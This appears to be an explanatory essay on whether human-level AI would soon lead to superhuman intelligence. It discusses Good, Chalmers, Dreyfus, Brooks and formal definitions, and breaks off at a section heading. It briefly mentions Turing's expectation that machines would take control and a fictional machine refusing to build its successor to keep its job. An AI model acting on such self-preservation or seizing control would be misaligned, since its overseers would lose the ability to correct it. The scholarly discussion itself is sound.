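# Does human-level machine intelligence lead to superhuman intelligence?

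## The question and where it comes from

Human-level AI is a machine at least as capable as an average human across the intellectual tasks people do. Superhuman intelligence is intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, by any margin. For about seventy-five years, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have expected human-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman intelligence.

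Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies computer science, concluded in 1951 that human-level machine intelligence would lead to superhuman intelligence. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes his view that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing added that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. His conclusion needs support, though, because a machine that equals people at everything they do has not yet exceeded them at anything. Much of the support later writers offer goes back to Irving John Good, a statistician who worked at Oxford and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Berkshire.

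### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

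The argument takes up only a few sentences. Most of the monograph is about how brains store memories and meanings, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. He also answered one objection, from a science-fiction story, that a machine might refuse to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good didn't think this would be a great difficulty, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

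The argument starts from an ultraintelligent machine, one that already far surpasses every human at every intellectual task, and is about what would happen next. It doesn't cover how such a machine would come to exist, so someone could accept every step and still doubt that a machine of ordinary human ability would ever lead to one.

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden argued on British television that there was no point in building a machine only as intelligent as a person, because people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build it, they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". His 1965 paper connects human-level machines to ultraintelligent ones only in that sentence, and he gave no reason for the figure.

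Good had written a longer version a few years before, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form, so the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and "the baby Newton and better" only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. This version includes at least the beginning of a reason, that the last stage of evolution was quick, but the costs are again guesses.

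Good had set a lower and vaguer threshold even earlier, in a December 1958 lecture at an IBM laboratory. In the published text, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the explosion begins once a machine is "good enough" for people to set it to designing a better one. He also suggested that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", so there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones.

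Over six years, the machine assumed to start the explosion became more capable. It was first a machine good enough to design a better one, then a mechanical Newton, and finally a machine far more intelligent than any person. Later writers mostly quote the 1965 version. Because that version starts with the most capable machine, it makes the explosion easiest to infer, but it also requires the most progress before the argument applies.

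### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step from human-level to superhuman intelligence in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "singularity", as many people do, to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. He wanted to set the reasoning out as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

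He distinguished three levels and labelled them AI, AI+ and AI++. The first two are human-level AI and superhuman intelligence as defined above. AI++ is superintelligence: intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be superhuman intelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).
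3. If there is superhuman intelligence, there will be superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Therefore there will be superintelligence (before too long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers calls premise 1 the equivalence premise. Premise 2 is the extension premise, or extension step, and premise 3 is the amplification premise, or amplification step.

Chalmers gives two main arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. For the extension step, he argues that people will probably reach human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He uses Good's reasoning only in the amplification step, where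 he adds the assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Anyone who asks whether human-level machines lead to superhuman ones assumes premise 1 and is asking about premise 2. That premise spans the whole upper half of the human range, because human-level AI only has to equal an average person, while superhuman intelligence has to exceed the most intelligent person alive. The amplification step is a much larger jump, from AI that exceeds the most intelligent person by any margin to AI that exceeds them by as much as a human exceeds a mouse.

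Chalmers defined his vague time words. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the separate periods, so it also means within centuries, with perhaps one more century allowed. He chose these limits to be cautious, and thought that reading "soon after" as "within years" would not be unreasonable. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and that he gave it a somewhat better than even chance of arriving by 2100.

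In the condition "absent defeaters", a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might destroy the necessary industry, or people might decide that a singularity would be a bad thing and forbid the research. Chalmers deliberately doesn't define a defeater as whatever would prevent a singularity, because the argument would then conclude only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. If human engineers lack the ability to build anything more intelligent than themselves, the argument is wrong, and their inability doesn't count as a defeater. The distinction is not always clear, and Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could fall on either side of it.

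To avoid some old disputes, Chalmers also assumes for the sake of argument that intelligence can be compared between systems, and he measures it by behaviour alone. A machine with superintelligent outputs would therefore count as superintelligent whether or not it was conscious, and it would change the world just as much either way.

### Possible, likely, soon, inevitable

Someone who says that machines will surpass us may mean that superhuman intelligence is possible, that it is likely, that it will come soon, or that nothing can stop it. Writers on the subject switch between these claims, sometimes within a page. Good, for example, wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once there was an ultraintelligent machine, but he called the arrival of that machine in the twentieth century only "more probable than not". It is easy to mistake his certainty about what would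 follow from the machine for certainty that it would arrive by then.

The claim that superintelligence is possible is the weakest of the four, and even it can be disputed. In 1962 Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it had none. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to critics of his earlier paper, Chalmers concedes that he has no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible, but says he would be surprised if human intelligence were close to the maximum.

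Likelihood is a matter of degree, and it usually comes with a condition attached. Muehlhauser (2012), in a short survey chapter, defends the claim that if people create human-level AI, there is a "good chance" that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. That sentence covers the extension and amplification steps together and leaves open how probable human-level AI is in the first place. (The same chapter makes a separate claim about that: a substantial chance before 2100.)

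"Soon" is ambiguous because it can mean soon from now or soon after human-level AI arrives. A person might think human-level AI is two centuries away and still expect superhuman intelligence within a year of its arrival. The dated forecasts in the literature count from now. Good guessed 1978 in his 1962 essay. Chalmers collects other forecasts, including two from the 1990s. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would come between 2005 and 2030, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI, predicted in 1996 a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later abandoned. The failure of a date like 1978 is evidence against its author's sense of timing. It has little bearing on the extension step, which is about how soon superhuman intelligence follows human-level AI, and nobody can test that by the calendar until human-level AI exists.

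Chalmers's "within centuries" sets only a latest date, so it is compatible with next year. He thinks human-level AI is more likely than not by 2100, which leaves open the possibility that some people alive in 2010 will live to see superintelligence. Prinz (2013), one of the philosophers who commented on the paper, fairly summarises it as holding that superintelligence is "likely, but not quite inevitable". He also reads it as holding that superintelligence will not come within the lifetime of anyone now living, which does not follow from Chalmers's dates.

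Few people have defended inevitability outright. The physicist Frank Tipler did, in another of the commentaries, though his argument doesn't involve machines that design machines. As Chalmers reports it, Tipler holds that the laws of physics require the universe to end in a special kind of collapse, that only intelligent action could steer the collapse that way, and that no carbon-based life could survive long enough to do it. Tipler concludes that there must be artificial intelligence. Chalmers says he lacks the expertise to assess the physics, though he expects most physicists to question key claims in it. He also points out that Tipler's argument doesn't rule out that machines at or below the human level could steer the collapse. Even if the argument worked, it wouldn't show that the inevitable form of artificial intelligence will arrive soon, since the steering would happen near the end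 of the universe.

### Speed and intelligence

Another argument, about speed, often accompanies Good's. Chalmers traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to Yudkowsky in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once the designers are machines running on the hardware they design, each doubling halves the calendar time needed for the next two years' worth of work. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules that out, but Chalmers argues that speed might still rise to whatever limit physics sets.

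The designers in that story think faster by the end, but they are no more intelligent. Chalmers therefore treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, and he stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. A human-level AI running a thousand times faster than a person is still human-level AI by that rule. Good did not think speed was sufficient either. He expected electronic components to run perhaps a million times faster than neurons, but he thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would still need an enormous number of parts working in parallel.

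The rule is easier to state than to apply. Chalmers asks his readers to imagine a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He puts this being many levels beyond us, if not as far as a human is beyond a mouse, then at least as far as a human is beyond a dog. Yet by his own stipulation, it might be no more intelligent than those geniuses. When the AI researcher Marcus Hutter objected that the boundary between speed and intelligence is not easy to draw, Chalmers agreed. He suggested separating faster hardware from better algorithms, which people can do reasonably well, and then stipulating which of them counts as intelligence.

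### How the commentators divided

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Chalmers's paper and later 26 commentaries on it by 28 authors. Nine were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. The others included two writers and people from physics, economics and psychiatry.

In his reply, Chalmers sorted the articles by their attitude to a singularity. About four endorse the claim that one is likely: those by Hutter, Tipler, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Another eleven or so lean that way or at least discuss the possibility sympathetically. Three, by the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz and the economist Robin Hanson, are mildly sceptical. About seven are thoroughly sceptical. The figures add up to 25 because Chalmers does not classify Richard Brown's commentary, which is mainly about consciousness.

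This count is a poor measure of opinion. Chalmers was classifying responses to his own paper, and he says only about twelve of the 26 articles are mainly about whether there will be a singularity, or AI at all. The count also covers the whole route to superintelligence, so it does not show how many authors accept the extension step.

The sceptics objected to different steps of the argument. Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn feared that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence (understanding, embodiment and culture respectively), so they doubted that it would reach the human level. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected to the amplification step. He argued that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the one before, approaches a limit, and he saw little reason to think superintelligence possible. Chalmers counts him among the seven wholehearted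 sceptics, but notes that McDermott allows for machines of superhuman intelligence, even hundreds of them.

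## Ladders and flight: what the analogies show

McDermott allowed that machines might pass people and then get little further. People often put a similar doubt in terms of ladders. A ladder gets someone onto a roof, and a longer ladder gets them higher, but no amount of lengthening turns a ladder into a way of flying. Perhaps the method that takes AI to the human level will likewise have little more to give. In steps, the argument is:

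1. Some methods reach a certain height and cannot go far above it, however much people improve them.
2. The method that first produces human-level AI may be one of these.
3. Therefore, that method may not go far beyond the human level.

Sceptics sometimes drop the "may" and conclude that AI will stall near the human level. They would then have to show that the method really is like a ladder, and a story about a roof contains no information about AI. With the "may" left in, the argument predicts nothing. It is an objection to people who infer, from the fact that machines have come this far, that the same methods will take them much further. (The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium, uses the ladder for something else, the ranking of minds on rungs from small animals up to geniuses, which he calls a misconception.)

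### The tree and the first step

It is unclear who first used the ladder wording. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, an essay from about 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks mentions the story that "building longer and longer ladders will not get us to the Moon" without crediting anyone, as if his readers know it. A much earlier version of the same idea uses a tree instead of a ladder.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of AI papers, claimed that the field was making tangible progress, and defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards flying to the Moon.

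Dreyfus backed up the joke with examples of stalled research. In about 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that played legal but weak chess on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, he wrote, the only improvement seemed to be that a machine now played poorly on a full-sized board. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but in 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program Simon had written with two colleagues. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. Dreyfus judged that the main result was a better idea of how complicated syntax and meaning are.

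Dreyfus saw two ways to read this record. Progress might be getting harder as the field neared a limit, just as a body becomes harder to accelerate as it nears the speed of light. Or researchers might be climbing a tree to get to the Moon, in which case more effort would bring no real progress, whereas near a limit it would still bring a little. Dreyfus favoured the second reading because he believed that people solve problems in ways no digital computer could copy. A chess player, for example, notices that one part of the board is interesting before calculating any moves there. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, the research institute that published the paper, had granted that machine intelligence might have an upper bound, but he saw no evidence that the machines of the day were close to it. Dreyfus replied that the current difficulties suggested they were.

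He later called the underlying mistake the first-step fallacy, and credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with spotting it. People who describe an early success as a first step assume that there is a last step and that it lies in the same direction. In a passage Dreyfus quotes, Bar-Hillel recalls that machine translation researchers solved many problems in their first year and felt that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

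Computers later did well at both chess and translation, but by different methods. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by examining far more positions than earlier programs could. Dreyfus had expected the limits of such programs to become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". He was wrong about chess, where a longer ladder was enough. Translation improved once researchers replaced hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules with programs that learn from large collections of text. Dreyfus was right about the old translation method, but wrong that success required an entirely different kind of computer. Both fields looked stuck in 1965, and nobody could have told from the stagnation alone which one needed more of the same method and which needed a new one.

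### Brooks's Moon

Brooks compares the history of AI to the history of flight. He likens AI research from 1956 onwards to the balloons, tethered kites and gliders that first put people into the air. About a decade before he wrote, he says, deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on data) did for AI what a light enough engine did for aviation when it made powered flight possible. He expects this kind of AI to transform ordinary life, business and geopolitics, as aeroplanes did. He also expects engineers to rebuild it completely. No modern aircraft engine works like those of 1903 or 1920, and he thinks deep learning will come to seem quaint too.

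In his analogy, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon. Another hundred years of improving aeroplanes would not have got anyone there, because an aeroplane needs air to hold it up. People had to invent rockets, which share some technology with aeroplanes but work on different principles.

Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. If density stays fixed, a planet's surface gravity grows in proportion to its diameter. He thinks today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit from an Earth twice as wide. On an Earth four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be enough. Orbital speed doubles when the diameter doubles, and the ratio of a rocket's fuelled mass to its empty mass rises exponentially with the speed it has to reach. A rocket that needs a ratio of 10 on Earth would need about 100 on a planet twice as wide and about 10,000 on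 one four times as wide. Brooks says that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets could reach the Moon, because nobody knew how chemical reactions compared with Earth's gravity. He thinks people know just as little now about what human-level intelligence will take.

In Brooks's analogy, the Moon stands for human-level intelligence, so he is doubting what Chalmers calls the equivalence premise, or at least its date, rather than the extension step. He doesn't discuss what would happen after machines reached that level. Someone could accept his whole essay and still expect superhuman intelligence a year after the first human-level machine. The analogy would even seem to support this view, since a rocket that can reach the Moon needs only about 1 per cent more speed at departure to escape Earth's gravity altogether. This fact about rockets is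 not evidence about AI, but it shows that the same analogy can be used to doubt one step and support the next.

In surveys of experts on when human-level AI will arrive, Brooks usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person does. He says he started with this belief and then found an analogy that works, so the analogy illustrates his view but can't be one of his reasons for holding it.

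The essay predicts that no improvement on the basic architecture of then-current AI will reach human-level intelligence within 100 years. In late 2026, systems built on deep learning write working software, solve research problems in mathematics and score above human experts on some tests. Whether any of them matches an average person across the whole range of intellectual tasks is disputed, so the forecast is still open. But with about 94 years left to run, it looks much less safe than it did in 2020.

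These results fit the picture of a single, distant Moon even less well. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" AI, which covers systems that are superhuman in restricted applications and far below people elsewhere. Schneider uses it to criticise the assumption that AI moves in a line from narrow systems to human-level ones and on to superintelligence. A spacecraft can't be past the Moon in some respects and still on the ground in others. A reader commenting on Brooks's essay made the related complaint that the space between Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas there are many useful partial achievements between present AI and human-level AI, each of which may teach people something about what a mind is. The reader preferred a comparison with chemists, who slowly learned to make organic molecules once thought to require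 a vital force. Another comment adds that useful intermediate products can encourage people to keep building longer ladders, though some of these products may become parts of the eventual rocket.

People would also find it hard to agree that Brooks's forecast had failed. Much recent progress came from training language models, by trial and error, to reason at length before they answer. Brooks gives no rule for deciding whether a change like that is an improvement to an existing technology, like a better aeroplane, or a new one, like the first rocket. If human-level AI arrived in 2035 from some descendant of today's systems, his defenders could say that it had depended on a new technology after all.

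### Aircraft and birds

Other people use flight to argue the opposite. Within about thirty years of the first powered flight, aeroplanes were flying faster and higher than any bird. Their designers kept the principle of a wing moving through air and ignored the flapping, feathers and muscles. The speed of the fastest bird had no bearing on how aeroplanes worked, and designers passed it without having to do anything special.

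*Human-level is not the limit*, a short web explainer, points out that people have built skyscrapers much larger than themselves, bulldozers much stronger and aeroplanes much faster. It argues that machines can similarly become much more capable than people at general problem-solving. *plenty of room above us* argues similarly from arithmetic, at which machines passed people long ago. It calls the human level "a minor pit stop" and finds no reason in principle why machines couldn't pass people by a similar margin at designing technology or at general reasoning.

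Aircraft are better compared with birds than with people, because the extension step is about reaching a natural standard and then exceeding it, and people can't fly at all. Even so, aircraft passed birds only at the things their designers wanted, such as speed, height and load. No aeroplane can land on a twig, live on insects or reproduce. If builders had to match a bird at everything before they could claim success, they would still be trying, and human-level AI is defined in a similarly demanding way.

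Arithmetic is an awkward example for the side that cites it. Calculators far outperform people at it, which shows that the gap between a machine and a person can be very large. But no improvement to the calculator ever produced a general reasoner, which makes arithmetic an excellent example of a ladder.

### Extendible methods

Whether a method is more like a ladder or more like a wing is roughly what Chalmers is asking when he asks whether it is extendible, or easy to improve. His argument for the extension step runs:

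1. If there is human-level AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If they produce it by an extendible method, they will soon afterwards have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield superhuman intelligence.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, superhuman intelligence will come soon after human-level AI.

Chalmers thinks that steps 2 and 3 follow immediately from the definition of "extendible", so the only question is whether step 1 is true. Not every method qualifies. Biological reproduction is the standard way to make human-level intelligence, and people who got better at it would not thereby have cleverer babies. (He allows that genetic engineering might change this.)

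Brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes, has a similar problem. Improving an emulation makes it more faithful, and a perfectly faithful emulation of an average brain has average intelligence. Similarly, copying a bird more closely makes a mechanical bird more like a real one, but doesn't make it surpass one. Emulations might still speed up progress, since people could run them on faster hardware or in large clusters, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works. But Chalmers concludes that some other path would have to supplement emulation. He therefore also allows a weaker version of step 1, in which people first reach the human level by a method that isn't extendible, and that method soon leads them to one that is.

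Chalmers expects the other main routes to human-level AI to be extendible. Programmers can improve almost every program written so far. If human-level AI came from machine learning, researchers could improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer. They could do the same with artificial evolution, which breeds programs by variation and selection. Chalmers also appeals to the record of information technology, where each new product soon becomes obsolete.

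That record supports the claim that software can be improved, but not any claim about how much. A word processor from 2026 is better than one from 1990, but nobody would say it surpasses the older one as far as a person surpasses a mouse. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues more generally that the case for rapid growth to superintelligence rests on growth assumptions without enough support. McDermott denies, on grounds of computational complexity, that extendible methods exist at all. A method is extendible only if it can be improved further, so calling machine learning extendible at the human level assumes an answer to the question that the ladder analogy raises.

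Machine learning also includes methods that differ on this point. A language model first learns to predict human writing, which loosely resembles emulation, though a model that learns from thousands of specialists may end up knowing more than any one of them. Developers then reward the model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. The checker accepts a correct proof whether or not any person could have found it, so this part of the training has no built-in limit at the human level. The case for calling machine learning extendible is much stronger where such checks exist than where the only standard is what a person would have said.

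### How long the ladder has to be

The ladder argument is about going far beyond the human level, but the extension step only requires going slightly beyond it. If the roof stands for the most intelligent person, a ladder that reaches just above the roof is long enough.

A little notation makes the point exact. Assume, as Chalmers does, that a single scale of intelligence exists. Let *a* be the level of an average person, *m* the level of the most intelligent person, and *c* the highest level that people can reach by improving a given method. If the method has produced human-level AI, then *c* ≥ *a*. It can produce superhuman intelligence if *c* > *m*. So the method falls short of the extension step only if

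*a* ≤ *c* ≤ *m*.

If *c* lies just above *m*, superhuman intelligence arrives, but the amplification step is in doubt, at least for that method. Chalmers himself describes something close to this kind of ladder. Drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants might raise human brains above any present human level, but he suspects that such enhancement would be "at best a first stage", because a biological core would limit speed and perhaps thinking too.

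A sceptic about the extension step therefore has to say that the method stops working somewhere inside the human range. Chalmers finds it implausible that the limits on what people can create would happen to fall there. How implausible this is depends on how wide the range from *a* to *m* is compared with the full range where *c* might lie, and nobody knows either width.

Some writers assume that the human range must be narrow because human brains are so alike, and they expect AI to pass from the level of a dull person to that of Einstein almost at once. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects this reasoning, because the smartest humans may just be better instances of the same design. Two engines built from one drawing can perform differently because the parts fit better in one of them, and an engineer working from a different drawing learns nothing from this about how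 to match the better engine. If that is right, getting from average to best could take AI designers a lot of work even though the brains look much the same. This also weakens step 3 of Chalmers's argument, because a method could be easy to improve slightly and still produce systems less intelligent than the smartest person.

I think the objection succeeds against the claim that the climb will be almost instant.

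 It does less damage to the extension step itself, which allows decades for the climb.

### Changing the method

The ladder and Moon analogies both concern what one method can do, but people can change methods. Chalmers discusses the worry in terms of hill-climbing, in which designers make small changes to a system and keep those that improve it. They may end up at a local maximum, a design that no small change improves even though better designs exist. He thinks this is unlikely to be a serious obstacle, because intelligent systems can vary in an enormous number of ways and only one of those ways needs to lead to improvement.

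He gives no calculation, but a simple one shows what his reply depends on. Suppose a design can vary in *n* independent ways, and each small change has probability *p* of failing to help. The chance that nothing helps is *pⁿ*. With *n* = 100 and *p* = 0.9, that is about 1 in 38,000. With *p* = 0.999, it is about 90 per cent. A large number of dimensions therefore helps very little if improvements are very rare. In a real system, the ways of changing it also aren't independent, and designers would still have to find the changes that help.

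Chalmers's other reply is that designers can also use "hill-leaping", which means seeing a promising area some distance away and going straight to it. Translation researchers did this when they turned from rules to learning. The invention of rockets was a leap too, so Brooks's own story contains one. A prediction in 1903 that no aeroplane would ever reach the Moon would have been correct, but rockets took people there sixty-six years later.

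The timing of leaps is unpredictable, though. The sixty-six years between the first powered flight and the Moon landing stretch the "within decades" that Chalmers allows for the extension step, and people had worked out the principles of rocketry long before they needed them for the Moon. He admits that neither climbing nor leaping may reach some areas of intelligence. He claims only that there is good reason to think the two together can go well beyond ordinary human capacities. That answers the objection that a stalled method would rule out superhuman intelligence, but it leaves open how long the stall would last.

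### What an analogy can establish

The ladder is a counterexample to the claim that whatever reaches a given level can go far beyond it. One counterexample is enough to show that the inference from human-level AI to something far above it is not valid by its form alone. Aircraft refute the opposite claim, that engineers who match nature's best must stop there.

A defender of the analogies could claim only that technologies which reach a natural standard usually pass it, not that they must. This is a better argument, but it needs a fair sample, and a list of bulldozers, aeroplanes and calculators contains only successes. The list should also include forgery. A forger who keeps getting better at copying a Vermeer ends up with an exact copy, because the original sets the standard, whereas an aeroplane doesn't have to resemble a bird. Ladders and birds can't show which of these cases AI is like.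 For that, people would need to know how its designers train it, whether its results keep improving as it passes human levels of performance, and what other methods the designers could use.

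## What a definition of superhuman intelligence has to specify

People have to decide how to compare a machine's results with a human's before they can say the machine has passed the human level. Chalmers mostly takes a measure of intelligence for granted and doesn't say how to construct one, but the choice of measure can change which of the two ranks higher. Suppose a test covers three abilities, and a reference human scores 60, 60 and 60 while a machine scores 95, 90 and 30. On a plain average, the machine is ahead by 71.7 to 60. If it has to beat the human on every ability, it fails. If the tester weights the abilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, because the third matters most for the work at hand, the machine is behind by 55 to 60.

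Anyone who defines superhuman intelligence makes at least seven choices of this kind, openly or by default:

1. which humans the machine has to beat
2. which tasks count
3. how to combine the scores
4. how much time, computing power and outside help each side gets
5. how large the lead has to be
6. whether the scale only ranks systems or also gives a meaning to "twice as intelligent"
7. whether behaviour alone counts, or the inner workings too

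### Which humans

Suppose four people take a test of three abilities. Three are specialists, who each score 90 on a different ability and 50 on the other two. The fourth is an all-rounder who scores 70 on everything. The group averages 65 on each ability. The all-rounder is the best person overall, since each specialist averages only 63.3. A machine that scores 80 on all three abilities easily beats the all-rounder, but a specialist beats the machine on each ability. If the specialists form a team and divide the work, the team scores 90 on all three.

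In Chalmers's sense, a machine is superhuman if it surpasses the person with the greatest overall intelligence. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter, requiring it to surpass every person at every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a similar standard in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, where he required an intellect that easily beats "the best human brains" in nearly every field, from science to social skills. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he changed this to one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly all "domains of interest". People usually quote the later wording, which doesn't mention the best brains. Most readers probably still assume that comparison, but the wording also allows a comparison with ordinary people.

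*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is more precise, ranking AI systems by how many people they outperform. Different writers use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean anything from human-level AI to something far beyond it. In the summary of the scheme given by *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans.

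Because the scheme compares machines with "skilled" people, a competent system can be well above the average human that Chalmers uses for human-level AI. An average person can't translate Finnish into Korean at all, so a machine that does it badly already beats most people, but it may be worse than every professional translator. At the superhuman level, the machine has to beat a different champion at each task, which is harder than beating the best all-rounder. How many tasks it must win remains open, since "most" could mean 51 per cent or 95.

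A definition can also compare the machine with an institution. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of skilled work. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, chose this high standard partly because one AI system may run as millions of copies, which makes it unclear whether to compare it with a person or a crowd.

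They also limit the experts to technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without some such limit, the human standard keeps changing, because people with better tools and textbooks can do more. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Chalmers instead fixes the human baseline at current standards and counts people with brain implants as artificial systems, so a sufficiently enhanced person would count as superhuman AI.

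A system could be more intelligent than any one person and still be far less capable than this imaginary research field of 20,000 experts working together. Genewein and colleagues accept that a machine that reached only expert level, but in a very broad range of subjects, would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in all of them.

### Which tasks

A definition of superhuman intelligence needs a broad set of tasks, because intelligence in the ordinary sense includes coping with new problems. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, but Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

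Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" leaves open whose interest counts. Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value in real life for economic, social or artistic reasons, according to a summary by the news site The Decoder. At the superhuman level they also include tasks beyond any human ability, as Fortune (2024) notes. A machine with any ability at such a task outperforms all humans, so including enough of these tasks would make superhuman scores easy to get.

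Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing at all by including every task that a computer program can describe. They start from an informal definition, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is then:

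Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is one environment. It gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any sequence of moves.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
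- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

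Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but an intelligence test would mark 58 as wrong. (*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the broad aim of the definition but rejects this reason for the weighting.)

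The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess but little anywhere else, and chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight. A very simple program that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards would score higher, because it can exploit patterns in many environments. AIXI scores highest. It is an ideal agent, which no computer could run exactly, that weighs every environment consistent with its experience and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

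Legg and Hutter find it much harder to place people on their scale. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very highly compared with some machine-learning programs, but say it is hard to know without experiments. This is a serious gap for defining *superhuman* intelligence, because the scale runs from random behaviour to AIXI and nobody has established where humans fall on it.

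It is also impossible to calculate a score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward". The definition also requires choosing a reference computer. Legg and Hutter argue that switching computers changes every *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so even a 20-bit difference could change the relative weight of two environments about a millionfold.

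### How to combine the scores

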